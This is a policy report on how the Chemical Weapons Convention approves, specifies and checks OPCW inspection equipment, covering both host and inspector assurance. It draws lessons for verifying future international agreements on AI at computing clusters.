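# Approving and checking inspection equipment: the Chemical Weapons Convention and AI clusters

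## Why both sides check inspection equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, bans its member states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a member state may not use them even in retaliation for a chemical attack. Members must also destroy any chemical weapons they hold and the factories that made them, and accept inspections on their own territory by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

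Many of those inspections take place at commercial plants that have nothing to do with weapons, because the treaty defines chemical weapons partly by intent. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Testing a chemical doesn't show what its holder intends, so states declare which plants handle the chemicals of concern, and inspectors check on site.

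According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms that expect a visit, inspectors check that the plant's declaration is accurate, that no listed chemical has gone to a prohibited use, and that there is no undeclared production of the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, which have little or no use outside weapons. Much of the work is checking records. After walking round the plant, the team goes through production records, invoices and stock counts. At plants handling listed chemicals, it also draws up a mass balance to check that the amounts received and produced match the amounts used, sold, lost or still held. Inspectors take samples for chemical analysis less often.

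An inspection team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if it will take samples. They belong to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, which also owns the equipment they carry. The country being inspected, called the "inspected State Party" in the treaty, acts through a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. In the UK, this office is in the energy ministry and normally sends two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down to escort the team. The company that runs the plant provides staff who know where everything is. The state and the company together are the host, and the OPCW is the inspectorate, which inspects and then relies on the readings.

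### What each side fears

Inspectors bring a lot of equipment, from chemical analysers to duct tape. Part I of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex, defines "approved equipment" as the devices and instruments that the team needs for its duties and that the Technical Secretariat has certified. The host has to let this equipment into a working chemical plant and has reasons to be wary of it.

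The first reason for the checks is to protect trade secrets. A gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer separates a sample into its components and identifies each one from the masses of its fragments. An inspector who runs a sample to look for a nerve-agent ingredient could also learn every additive in the company's best-selling product. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) therefore requires that analytical instruments be able to suppress information unrelated to the inspection. Cameras could also reveal trade secrets, so under the treaty the host's own people take the photographs that the inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy.

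A device might also transmit. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026), issued by the Technical Secretariat in April 2026, lists an Apple AirTag among its new purchases. An AirTag is a coin-sized tag that emits a radio signal, which nearby phones detect and use to report its position. The notice lists it as tracking equipment but does not specify where inspectors will carry it, and it may stay in their luggage. Still, even a host that does not suspect the OPCW of anything might object to a location beacon inside a restricted building.

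The third worry is that equipment could cause an explosion. Some plants contain vapour that a spark from an ordinary battery-powered lamp can ignite. The same notice includes a head torch certified for explosive atmospheres, and the 2010 list requires any electrical item that inspectors may use in such places to be "intrinsically safe", meaning it cannot release enough energy to ignite the vapour.

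The inspectorate, in turn, worries that someone may swap or alter its equipment after it leaves The Hague. For example, someone could get at the analyser overnight and delete the one entry that matters from the library of known chemicals it compares samples against. The next morning the analyser would seem to work normally but would fail to identify that chemical. Inspectors routinely take precautions against tampering. The UK government tells companies that the equipment travels in sealed bags and that the team locks and seals its room on site whenever it leaves, including at night.

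The other possibility is that the instrument belongs to the host and reads falsely. Suppose a plant makes 500 tonnes a year of a controlled chemical and weighs its output on a scale set to read two per cent low, so its books show 490 tonnes. Someone can divert ten tonnes while the plant sells the other 490, which the buyers weigh correctly on their own scales. Recorded production matches recorded sales, so the mass balance shows no gap. For the less dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2, the treaty's middle category, ten tonnes a year is the threshold above which a plant becomes subject to inspection.

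These examples are invented, and typical visits are not like them. The UK receives about ten inspections a year and reports that most end without incident. But a treaty also has to work when a host cheats or an inspector spies, and either would try to hide it.

### Two kinds of assurance and one confusing word

Host assurance is the host's confidence that a device is safe and reveals only what the two sides agreed. Inspector assurance is the inspectorate's confidence that the device gives true readings and that nobody has altered it. The clearest account of both comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors may have to measure a warhead without learning its design. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls the process that produces host assurance "certification" and the process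 that produces inspector assurance "authentication". According to Brotz, both test whether the equipment does what the parties agreed it would do, and nothing else.

Even if both sides hold equipment to the same standard, each has to look for the faults that would harm its own interests and can't rely on the other's result. An inspectorate that checks only accuracy will miss a hidden transmitter, which can leave every reading correct. A host worried about leaks will approve a scale that reads two per cent low, because the error reveals no secrets.

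Who supplied the device also matters. Brotz proposes a strict rule that the supplier is whoever last had sole control of it, regardless of where it was bought. The AirTag came from Coolblue, a retailer in Rotterdam, but once the Technical Secretariat has kept it in its own storage, it counts as the inspectorate's device, with any changes the inspectorate may have made. An identical tag that the host bought and had waiting for the inspectors would count as the host's. The rule becomes awkward when the host takes the inspectors' analyser into a back room to examine it thoroughly, because the analyser then counts as host-supplied. The examination gives the host more assurance about the device but leaves the inspectorate with less.

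The Chemical Weapons Convention uses "authenticate" differently from nuclear specialists. Paragraph 29 of Part II of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* obliges the Technical Secretariat to attach "documents and devices to authenticate its designation and approval of the equipment". These let a host official at the airport confirm that an item belongs to the Secretariat and is of an approved type. A nuclear specialist would take the word to mean showing the inspectors that the instrument reads correctly, which these documents do not do.

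"Certified" also means different things in the two fields. Under the CWC, the inspectorate certifies its own equipment, whereas in the nuclear literature the host certifies the equipment.

Nuclear specialists also disagree among themselves about what "authentication" means. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a paper from a task force of U.S. government experts, warned that Americans apply the term to equipment, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, applies it to data and calls the checking of equipment "vulnerability assessment". *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) uses the term for both confidence that hardware and software report accurately and confidence that the data came from the specified device, in the right time window, without later changes. Both matter in practice because an accurate instrument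 is of little use if someone can edit its output before it reaches the inspector. The terms "host assurance" and "inspector assurance" avoid the confusion because each names the party being assured.

### Four paragraphs of the Verification Annex

The CWC's basic rules on equipment take up four paragraphs of Part II of the Verification Annex.

- Paragraph 27 lets the team bring onto the site any approved equipment that the Technical Secretariat considers necessary, and the host may not restrict it except through the check in paragraph 29.
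- Paragraph 28 puts the equipment in the custody of the Technical Secretariat, which chooses, calibrates and approves it and must protect it against unauthorised alteration.
- Paragraph 29 gives the host the right to inspect the equipment at the point of entry, the designated airport or border post, with team members present, and to exclude any item that does not match the approved description or lacks its authentication documents and devices.
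- Paragraph 30 covers equipment that the team finds on site and wants to use: the host must grant the request "to the extent it can".

The paragraphs address the two fears mostly through separate measures. Custody and protection against alteration give the inspectorate its assurance. The check on arrival gives the host some assurance too, and because team members are present during the check, the equipment is never under the host's sole control. In its commentary, the U.S. government calls the host's power under paragraph 29 a "limited right". As written, the paragraph lets the host check only the equipment's identity and description. A host that wants to know what happens inside the equipment has to find out earlier or trust the Technical Secretariat.

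Most hosts can reasonably extend some of that trust, because they belong to the OPCW and its member states jointly adopted the list of approved equipment. When they adopted the list in 2010, the member states also recorded their understanding that a host may limit the use of certain items, even after admitting them, to protect confidential information or safety.

Paragraph 30 is where the inspectorate is most vulnerable, because the instrument it borrows has been in the host's hands all along. The paragraph also binds the host only loosely. On the American reading, the state may refuse a request if a private company does not want to lend its equipment. The treaty goes further at sites where a state is destroying chemical weapons. Inspectors there may examine any host instruments they plan to rely on and have them tested in their presence, and the host has the same right over instruments the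 inspectors use or install. These matching rights are the treaty's clearest sign that both sides have something to fear from a measuring device.

### The same problem at an AI cluster

No treaty yet sends inspectors into the buildings where companies and governments develop artificial intelligence, but researchers have begun to ask how one might. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a rule that developers must test a powerful model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before they release it widely. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to know which models a developer had trained, and with what data and code.

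That information is held in an AI cluster, which consists of linked AI chips, with their servers and network, used to train or run models. Baker and colleagues focus on activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and some proposals apply to sites with a hundred thousand or more. As in a chemical plant, legitimate and forbidden work can look the same from outside, because the same chips can train both permitted and prohibited models.

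The host's secrets are more concentrated in an AI cluster than in a chemical plant. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a matchbox. Someone who steals a chemical recipe must still build a factory to use it, while someone who steals weights needs chips to run them but can skip the training that produced them.

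For this reason a cautious operator may surround its most sensitive cluster with an air gap. Strictly, this means that no data connection joins the system to the outside world, but writing on AI verification often uses the term more loosely to allow one controlled link. An inspector's device is a problem in either case, because an instrument that someone carries in, plugs in and later carries out is itself a slow data connection. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in CWC inspections. Before inspectors leave a British plant, their escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives.

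Some of the tension eases if the inspectorate can collect proof without collecting the data. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file. A host could give the inspectorate the hash of a record today and keep the record itself. If the inspectorate later asks to check the record, recalculating the hash will show whether the record has changed. This commits the host to a version of events without disclosing it, provided that the contents are not so predictable that someone could guess them and test the guess. The hash cannot show that the record was true in the first place. Establishing that requires a person or device to observe the cluster at work, which again raises the question of whose device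 to use.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the problem in terms an OPCW inspector would recognise. They call the host the "Prover" and the inspectorate the "Verifier", and propose a device, so far only a design, that would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. The device must prevent the Prover from smuggling significant amounts of information past it and the Verifier from using it to extract the Prover's secrets.

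Under the CWC, inspectors can bring a device on site because the member states have approved its type, an international body has kept it in custody, and the host has looked it over on arrival. Looking over a device full of chips and software tells the host very little, and the more deeply the host examines it, the less reason the inspectorate has to trust its readings afterwards. The problem is how to admit an inspectorate's device to an isolated AI cluster while assuring the host that its secrets are safe and the inspectorate that the readings are reliable.

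## Putting an instrument on the OPCW's approved list

The OPCW's member states agree well before any inspection what each kind of instrument may do. They record this in a list of approved equipment, with a written specification for nearly every entry. Under the Verification Annex, the Technical Secretariat drafts the list and proposes updates, and the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, approves both. Proposals normally go first to the Executive Council, a group of 41 elected member states that meets several times a year.

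A host government can first limit a device by commenting on its draft specification, before the device is added to the list. It can insist, for example, that a camera keep no pictures once its memory card is removed. By the time the camera reaches the airport, officials can no longer change its design. Approval also helps the inspectorate, because a host has little ground for refusing an instrument whose limits it approved itself. Agreeing on those limits can take years.

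### From proposal to approval

The Conference adopted its first list on 23 May 1997, less than four weeks after the treaty came into force. A correction dated the same day, the OPCW's *List of Approved Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (1997), removed personal chemical dosimeters, which measure the wearer's exposure, from the list. Their entry had included the remark "Specifications not approved yet".

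After a year of inspections, the Secretariat knew what equipment its inspectors lacked. It set up a task force under the head of its Technical Support Branch, and in October 1998 the Director-General, who runs the Secretariat, sent the Conference the resulting OPCW document, *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998). Many of the requests were for everyday items. Inspectors had no approved rain clothing or sun hats. They wanted duct tape to close the gap between their gloves and their protective suits, a miner's lamp that would leave both hands free, and a compressor to fill air cylinders on site, because full cylinders had to be shipped as dangerous goods.

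The task force also asked that the camera specifications stop excluding digital models. An inspector can seal a digital camera in a protective bag, take it into a contaminated area and print the pictures straight away. An instant camera is hard to fit into such a bag, so both the camera and its prints come out contaminated. A film camera can go in under a cover, but somebody has to develop the film, which costs money and puts the host's secrets at risk.

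Some of the proposed equipment would have stayed on site between visits to make verification cheaper, particularly at plants that destroy chemical weapons. It included closed-circuit cameras that could store a month of recordings, monitors fixed to the outside of pipes to detect flow, and trackers that could report the position and condition of sensitive items to The Hague by satellite.

In April 1999 the Secretariat proposed the sun hat, the duct tape, the miner's lamp and the compressor to the Executive Council. Member states approved them on 30 November 2010, more than eleven and a half years later. The Council had approved a roll of duct tape for the sampling kit in November 2006, but in 2010 the OPCW noted that inspectors still needed approval to tape their suits with it. The 2010 list does not include the closed-circuit cameras, flow monitors or trackers. The decision does not explain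 their absence or the delay in approving the other items. Fear of espionage is unlikely to have delayed the sun hat, so it seems that even a harmless proposal can be delayed for years if no one pushes it. The missing monitoring equipment matters more for this report than the delays do, because proposals for AI clusters rely heavily on devices that stay in place.

In October 2002 the member states adopted rules for adding items to the approved list. A year later, the OPCW's *Procedures for Revising the Technical Specifications for Approved Equipment* (2003) set out how to change the specification of an item already on it. The Director-General drafts the change, sends it to every member state, considers any comments that arrive within 60 days and passes the draft to the Council with the results. The Council can then approve the change by itself, whereas a new item still has to go to the Conference.

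The approval of a temperature logger, a small battery-powered recorder, shows how new items are added when nobody objects. The Secretariat had no reliable way of knowing whether heat or cold had spoiled the drugs in its medical kits or the samples in its transport containers. In October 2003 the Director-General circulated a note that set out the need, the required accuracy of half a degree, and the cost of ten loggers at €200 each. He also rejected the alternatives, because insulation would make the kits bigger and heavier, and throwing away drugs that might be sound was wasteful. No state sent a negative comment. The Council recommended the logger in March 2004, and the Conference approved it that November in the OPCW's *Item Recommended for Inclusion on the List of Approved Equipment* (2004).

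The process took nearly fourteen months for €2,000 worth of equipment. More than half of the delay came from the meeting schedule, because a recommendation the Council makes in March has to wait for the Conference's session at the end of the year. Inspectors could use the first logger from 2 March 2005, according to the OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025), a catalogue of the models the Secretariat has bought.

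Digital instant cameras went through the shorter approval process, because instant cameras were already on the list and only their specification had to change. Even so, the Council did not approve the change until October 2008, ten years after the task force asked for it. The first digital model in that category, a Canon Ixus, became available to inspectors in December 2009.

By then a full revision was under way. In April 2008 the Second Review Conference, a meeting that member states hold about every five years to assess the treaty, asked the Secretariat to review the whole list and stressed that states should be able to adjust it promptly as items become obsolete. It also told the Secretariat to consult the Scientific Advisory Board, the OPCW's panel of independent experts. The Board gave advice at two sessions, and the Secretariat included its suggestions in a March 2010 draft. Some states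 proposed amendments, which the Secretariat issued as a correction in September. The Council recommended the result in October, and the Conference adopted it on 30 November 2010. The new list kept the number of the 1997 decision with an asterisk added, C-I/DEC.71*.

Scientific advice seems to enter this process only when someone asks for it. Neither the 2003 procedure nor the decision on the temperature logger mentions the Board, though this omission matters little for a thermometer.

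### The list since 2010

The list appears not to have changed since. In November 2025 the OPCW still based its catalogue on the 2010 decision and cited no later amendment. The evidence for the following year is thinner. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, an online index, has 25 entries from mid-September to early November 2026, and none of their titles concerns the equipment list. The index describes itself as incomplete, and those entries do not cover the Conference's session at the end of 2026.

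When the Secretariat buys a model that fits an existing entry on the list, it notifies the member states and starts using the item about a month later, without going back to the Conference. In November 2021, for example, the OPCW announced several purchases that met the 2010 specifications and said it would start using them after 30 days. It issued seventeen such notices between May 2020 and August 2025, roughly three a year. The notices also invite governments to come and study the new items.

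Under this arrangement, the Conference's approval is the slow step. The 2010 revision added hand-held satellite telephones, which states had never approved. The Secretariat announced the first model in February 2011, and inspectors could carry it from 19 March, less than four months after the Conference's vote.

### Ninety-three entries and few brand names

The OPCW's 2010 list has 93 entries in six categories.

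| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General inspection equipment | 16 | GPS receiver, seals, cameras, tape measures |
| Administrative equipment | 16 | Notebook computer, calculator, satellite telephones |
| Analytical equipment | 8 | Gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, infrared spectrometer, sampling kits |
| Non-destructive evaluation equipment | 5 | X-ray, ultrasonic and neutron devices for examining closed containers |
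| Health and safety equipment | 41 | Masks, protective suits, gas detectors, duct tape |
| Medical equipment | 7 | First-aid kits, heat-stress monitors |

The last two categories, which make up just over half of the entries, are for protecting or treating people on the inspection. Few of these items can record anything about a plant, so the slow approval of some of them is harder to defend.

The states describe what most items must do and leave the choice of product to the Secretariat. The notebook computer, for instance, must weigh less than three kilograms and run for at least six hours on its battery. Some requirements do name brands. The notebook must run Windows and Microsoft Office, and one sample preparation kit must include Whatman number 4 filter paper.

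The reasons for preferring functions to brands are partly commercial. In their 2003 decision, member states reaffirmed that the Secretariat buys equipment through a process open to all of them, and a list of brands would favour the countries whose companies were on it. The OPCW also undertook to write specifications that commercially available equipment can meet. A host government that distrusts a certain model can therefore buy one, take it apart and learn how it works without handling the inspectors' own unit, so the inspectorate loses no assurance. However, the unit that arrives at the airport may still differ inside from the one the government examined.

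### Limits written into the specifications

An annex to the OPCW's 2010 decision sets general criteria for all inspection equipment. To protect the host's trade secrets, an analytical instrument must be able to suppress unrelated information and to report only whether a listed chemical is present. The host must be able to verify both capabilities at the point of entry. Inspectors must also be able to remove any detachable part that could retain chemicals or information from the site. Where possible, the same criteria apply to equipment that does no chemical analysis.

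Other criteria serve the inspectorate. Where applicable, equipment should have locks or seals against tampering, and suppliers must provide a report that validates its performance. Most equipment must still work properly after a vibration test equivalent to 400 kilometres in a military truck, a simulated flight at 11,700 metres and −50°C, and a drop of 30 centimetres onto a hard floor. An instrument that gives wrong readings because it was damaged in transit misleads inspectors just as an altered one would.

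Some limits apply to a single device, such as the GPS receiver. Inspectors use it to establish a site's location to within one second of latitude and longitude, or about 30 metres. The receiver must be incapable of emitting signals or connecting to other equipment, and inspectors must be able to clear its memory when they leave. The ban on transmitting does not hinder inspectors, because a GPS receiver works out its position just by receiving satellite signals. The ban on connections is harder to meet with shop-bought products, because hand-held receivers usually have a socket for a computer cable. The Secretariat has bought two Garmin models. It may disable the socket, but there is no explanation in the 2025 catalogue of how it deals with it.

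A satellite telephone has to transmit, so the states wrote a different rule for it. The telephone must not send unauthorised signals without the host's consent, and the host must be able to check that it doesn't. The larger satellite terminals must also be able to restrict which numbers a user can call.

The calculator must handle most scientific functions but "must not be programmable". The decision gives no reason. Presumably the states did not want approval of a calculator to let inspectors bring a pocket computer, with memory for notes and programs, into a plant.

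A digital instant camera must store its pictures on a removable card, and no data may remain in the camera once the card is out. The host then only has to control the card. However, many compact cameras have a small internal memory that they use when there is no card, so the Secretariat can't assume that an ordinary model complies.

A notebook computer's permanent storage must be removable in the same way, and its programs and components should be easy to check against verified originals. The second requirement is the only one of these limits that concerns what a device runs. It is worded more weakly, as a *should*, than the requirement that the GPS receiver *must* be incapable of transmitting.

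Seals mainly serve the inspectorate, which uses them to find out whether anyone has opened a door or container in its absence. Each seal needs a unique signature that inspectors can record, for instance in a photograph, and compare later. A trained operator must be able to close the seal in two minutes. Ideally nobody could restore a broken seal, but the minimum requirement is that rebuilding one without detection takes more than 150 hours. The states required that this figure be independently verifiable. Someone who can reach the inspectors' sealed room for twelve hours a night would need thirteen nights, far longer than the team is likely to leave the seal unchecked. It is less clear how long ten people sharing the work would need.

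### The gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer

Chemists normally use a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer to learn as much as possible about a sample. The OPCW wanted one that would identify the chemicals covered by the treaty and reveal nothing else. The specification in its 2010 list shows how it tried to get one.

The instrument's hardware can do more than inspectors may do with it, so the host relies on software to limit it. The hardware must detect molecular fragments with masses from 10 to 500 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one dalton), and a wider range is desirable. Software sets the mass range and sensitivity for each inspection. The Secretariat certifies every inspection-specific program, and member states may inspect any additional measures the Secretariat uses to limit the instrument.

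The instrument's library of known chemicals may contain only those relevant to the Convention, and it must be possible to limit it further to those relevant to a particular inspection. This prevents the library from identifying unrelated chemicals, such as an additive in the company's best-selling product. The entries come from the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which is updated separately, so the library can grow without changes to the 2010 specification. A group that validates additions to the database held its 62nd meeting in September 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank.

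The software can also run in a blinded mode that hides the detailed results. At an industrial plant, the inspector may see only whether a listed chemical is present or absent. This protects the host, but it also makes a wrong result harder to spot. An inspector who sees only the word "absent" probably won't notice if something odd has happened to the sample, whereas a chemist who sees the full spectrum might.

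A short library hides the name of the additive, but the raw measurements may still contain its pattern of fragments. Anyone who took those measurements home could compare them with a complete library. The specification therefore restricts where data can be stored. Instrument control and data collection both require a dedicated processor, and the analysis runs on a portable computer with a removable hard disk. The states prohibited hidden data storage in hardware or software.

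The parts that collect, store and compare data must also be separable from the parts that control the instrument. It must be possible to leave all data in memory that keeps its contents without power at the site, in the joint custody of the Secretariat and the host. If the parts were not separable, the Secretariat might have to leave a working instrument there along with the memory.

The specification includes tests to check that the instrument works. One uses malathion, a common insecticide from the same chemical family as the main nerve agents. When an inspector injects 50 billionths of a gram of it, the instrument should produce a signal at least ten times as strong as the background noise. The kit for preparing samples also contains a mixture of known chemicals in known amounts. These tests would reveal a damaged or badly adjusted instrument, but not the deletion of one nerve-agent ingredient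 from the library, because the malathion would still produce its signal.

Catching that requires comparing the installed software with a verified original. As with the notebook, the software "should" allow this comparison, and measures to prevent and detect unauthorised changes are only "advisable". The limits on the library and the rule on joint custody, however, are requirements. In this specification, the states therefore protected the host's secrets more strictly than they protected the inspectors' readings. They may have thought the Secretariat could protect the readings itself, since it keeps the instrument in its own custody.

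The infrared spectrometer, a second instrument for identifying chemicals, shows the limits of writing rules for products that other people design. Its specification includes the same rule on joint custody but omits the requirement to separate data storage from control. According to a footnote there, "this" (apparently the separation) is impossible with the available unit. The states could have insisted on the separation and gone without the instrument, but they accepted the available unit.

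### Generic or exact

The argument for generic specifications is mostly about speed. The OPCW's catalogue has thirteen models of notebook computer, all of which entered service under a single entry on the list. If the Conference had had to approve each model separately, each approval might have taken as long as the temperature logger's, and the manufacturer might well have stopped selling the model by then.

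The OPCW created work for itself where it tried to be exact. The sampling kit has an itemised list of contents, so changes to the kit went to the Executive Council. In March 2004, for example, the Council approved a 20-centimetre plastic ruler on the same day it recommended the temperature logger.

Exact figures also go out of date. The 2010 specification requires a notebook with a screen of 15 to 17 inches, yet in 2016 and 2018 the Secretariat announced two Dell models that its own catalogue describes as 14-inch. GoPro action cameras are listed as camcorders, which must have a powerful optical zoom, although their lenses are fixed. An uncooperative host could argue that such items do not meet the approved description and refuse to admit them. An inch of screen makes no difference to security, so specifying it exactly gives the host an excuse to refuse equipment without protecting it from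 anything. The ban on transmitting GPS receivers has aged much better because it describes the harm that the host wants to prevent.

One weakness of generic entries is that the Secretariat can stretch them. Since 2018 it has classed a device that the catalogue calls an "Iridium messenger and tracker" as a hand-held satellite telephone. If the Secretariat had entered it as a GPS receiver, the ban on emitting signals would have ruled it out. As a telephone, it may transmit with the host's consent. Inspectors may have good reasons to carry one, such as their safety in remote places, but the Secretariat is choosing which limits apply when it chooses the category.

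The Secretariat's notices restore some of the certainty lost with generic entries, because each names the make and model. The Secretariat is careful about this, at least for differences a host official can see. It issued a new notice for the second edition of a Casio calculator, and another when the look of a Lenovo notebook changed slightly.

The OPCW publishes much less about the parts of its equipment that a host official cannot see. The catalogue's entries for notebook computers give the make, model and dates, but no software version. Two notebooks of the same model can look identical and run different programs, and the Secretariat could replace the software on one without changing its entry. The 2010 requirement for a comparison with a verified original is meant for this case, but it does not specify who verifies the original, who keeps it, or whether the host ever gets a copy to compare.

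## The host's checks before and at the point of entry

A host can examine inspection equipment twice before the inspectors use it, first by studying each type of device long before any inspection and then by checking the individual items when the team lands. The Verification Annex deals only with the check on arrival, which has to fit into a few hours at an airport. The right to study equipment in advance comes from decisions of the member states, and it gives a host a much better chance of finding out how a device works inside.

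### In the Secretariat's custody

Until the team arrives, the host depends on the Technical Secretariat, which keeps the equipment in its custody and must designate, calibrate and approve it under paragraph 28 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex. Designating presumably means choosing which items inspectors may take. Calibrating means checking an instrument's readings against a known standard and correcting any error. The Secretariat must also, as far as possible, select equipment designed for the particular kind of inspection, and it must ensure that the equipment is "specifically protected against unauthorized alteration".

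The paragraph does not prescribe how to protect it. The OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016), an earlier edition of the catalogue of purchases, suggests some means, including hard transport cases, plastic pull-up seals in various colours, and red or orange adhesive seals with OPCW markings in English or French. Because the catalogue treats the pull-up seals as parts of the transport cases and lists them apart from the other seals, it is unclear whether they have to meet the 150-hour standard for seals in the 2010 list.

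This protection covers only "unauthorized" alterations, and the Secretariat can authorise its own, for example when it installs new software on a notebook computer. Custody and seals therefore give no assurance to a host that suspects the Secretariat or someone working inside it, so that host will want to do its own checks.

### Studying equipment before the trip

In their 2010 decision, the OPCW's member states agreed that each national authority should have access to every item on the approved list, and learn how inspectors use it, long enough before it is used on that country's territory. A state that finds it has been denied this access may refuse to let inspectors use the item there. In 2003, when they adopted the procedure for revising specifications, the member states had already cited a right to familiarise themselves with all listed equipment that the OPCW buys.

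The Secretariat does its part by issuing notices of new purchases. The OPCW lists 47 issued between July 1998 and October 2019. A typical notice, dated 30 October 2023, covered a Suunto compass, two Motorola chargers for hand-held radios, a laboratory coat and a torch for explosive atmospheres. It listed the supplier of each item, with a postal address, telephone number and email address, and gave the usual 30 days' notice. Governments that wanted to study the items could ring the acting head of the Operations and Planning Branch.

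A national authority that keeps the OPCW's notices on file can tell at the airport whether the Secretariat has announced the model in front of it. Some notices record changes that could not matter to a host's security. In November 2021 the OPCW announced an air compressor again because its line number on the list had changed from 17 to 38, and a brand of duct tape again because the remarks on its entry had changed to cover lengths of 5 to 50 metres.

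The Secretariat chose the 30-day notice period itself, since the 2010 decision requires only "a sufficient amount of time". The OPCW was already giving the same notice in 2008. A month is ample for checking a compass but short for a computer, because a national authority has to read the notice, arrange access and find a specialist who knows what to look for. A particular country may have longer, however, because the period runs until inspectors first use the item anywhere, and they may not bring it to that country for months.

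The Secretariat has not always given even a month's notice. According to the OPCW's 2016 catalogue, it announced a Dell notebook computer on Thursday 18 March 1999, and inspectors could use it from the following Monday. That date may be a misprint, as the catalogue seems to contain others. The catalogue also says that inspectors could use much of the original equipment from 29 April 1997, the day the treaty came into force, but the document it cites as informing member states about that equipment dates from July 1999. If both dates are right, inspectors could legally carry the equipment for more than two years before the Secretariat issued that document.

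A national authority also has to do this work routinely, because there is little time once the Secretariat announces an inspection. The UK government tells companies to expect at least 120 hours' notice at most plants, 48 hours at sites that handle Schedule 2 chemicals and, for Schedule 1 sites, 24 hours before the team arrives in the country. An official who only starts studying an unfamiliar instrument at that point has time to read its specification but not to do much more.

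It is less clear what a government may do with an item once it has access. The 2010 decision refers to "all the operational characteristics concerned" and to how inspectors will use the equipment, but the provision does not mention taking a device apart or reading its source code, the human-readable form of its software. This omission makes no difference for a tape measure, but it matters for the three encryption devices the Secretariat announced in August 2015, one of them for use with a Samsung phone. A demonstration would show an official how inspectors place an encrypted call, but probably not whether the device also records conversations in the room. The host can't find out by reading the device's traffic either, because the treaty entitles inspectors to use codes when they communicate with the Secretariat.

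### Refusing equipment the host could not study

The right of refusal in the 2010 decision is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Paragraph 27 allows no restriction except the one in paragraph 29, which lets a host exclude an item only if it does not match its description or lacks its authentication documents and devices. A computer can match its description and have the required documents and devices even if the host has never had a chance to study it. A strict reader could argue that the member states created a restriction the treaty rules out, since an ordinary decision of the Conference cannot amend the treaty.

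The wording of paragraph 29 suggests a reasonable answer. The check has to establish "to the satisfaction of the inspected State Party" that the item meets its description. The 2010 provision opens with "In order to satisfy the ISP" (inspected State Party), so the drafters seem to have regarded advance access as part of satisfying a host. Paragraph 27 also provides for regulations on approved equipment, as long as they accord with the Annex, and these were an obvious place for a rule about access.

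The Secretariat appears to accept this wider reading. For each item, its 2016 catalogue lists the notice that informed member states under the 2010 provision and, in the next column, the date the item became "legally deployable". This suggests that the Secretariat regards the notice as a legal condition for using the equipment, although it was sending such notices long before 2010.

The right to refuse an item is narrow because it depends on a denial of access. A government that ignored the invitation would have a weak case for refusing the item later, and disliking the manufacturer is not a ground for refusal. The state still has some discretion, because the provision applies when a state "finds" that it has been denied access. If a government asks to open one of the encryption devices and the Secretariat will only demonstrate it, the government could claim that it never had access to the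 device's operational characteristics, and the Secretariat could reply that it had shown them all. The provision does not settle who is right. A refusal on this ground would have a larger effect than a dispute at the airport, because it would keep the device out of every inspection in that country.

### The check on arrival

Paragraph 29 left the details of the airport check to the Conference. On 14 May 1997, nine days before it adopted the first equipment list, the Conference approved the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997). The procedures bind both sides. They give the host fairly broad powers to examine equipment, but limit those powers so that the host cannot use the examination to obstruct the inspection.

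The check starts with documents that the Secretariat must attach. These must give an item's description, technical specifications and operational requirements, and describe how the Secretariat designated, calibrated and approved it. The host's official can therefore compare the item with a written standard. The procedure also refers to authentication "devices" without defining them, though a tag or a seal with a serial number would presumably count.

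The host may then examine every item and choose its own method. It may inspect the equipment visually and carry out other non-destructive tests that help to show whether an item meets its description. It may also repeat the procedures the Secretariat used to calibrate and approve the equipment. The OPCW does not list permitted tests. Weighing an item, X-raying it or listening for radio signals would seem to qualify, provided the item still works afterwards. Taking a sealed instrument apart would be much harder to justify, because reassembling it could upset its calibration.

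The procedure allows the host to inspect software as well as hardware, which was far-sighted for 1997. But the host needs something to compare the software with, and the documents that the procedure specifies do not include a reference copy. A national authority could record a hash of the installed programs during its advance study, then recalculate it when the equipment arrives to see whether anything has changed.

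However, that comparison is only as reliable as the computer that performs it. If the host uses the inspectors' notebook to calculate its own hash, altered software could display the expected answer. If the host connects the notebook's disk to its own computer, it can trust the calculation, but the inspectors have to worry about what that computer might write to the disk or copy from it. The 1997 procedure does not deal with this problem. It only rules out changes to stored data that the equipment needs to work properly.

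The rule on data allows some changes, which is sensible because switching on a laptop usually alters its internal logs. It does cover the library of chemicals in a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, so a host official who deleted the entry for a nerve-agent ingredient would break the rule. He would also break a broader rule, which prohibits any test that makes equipment inoperable or interferes with its functions "in any way".

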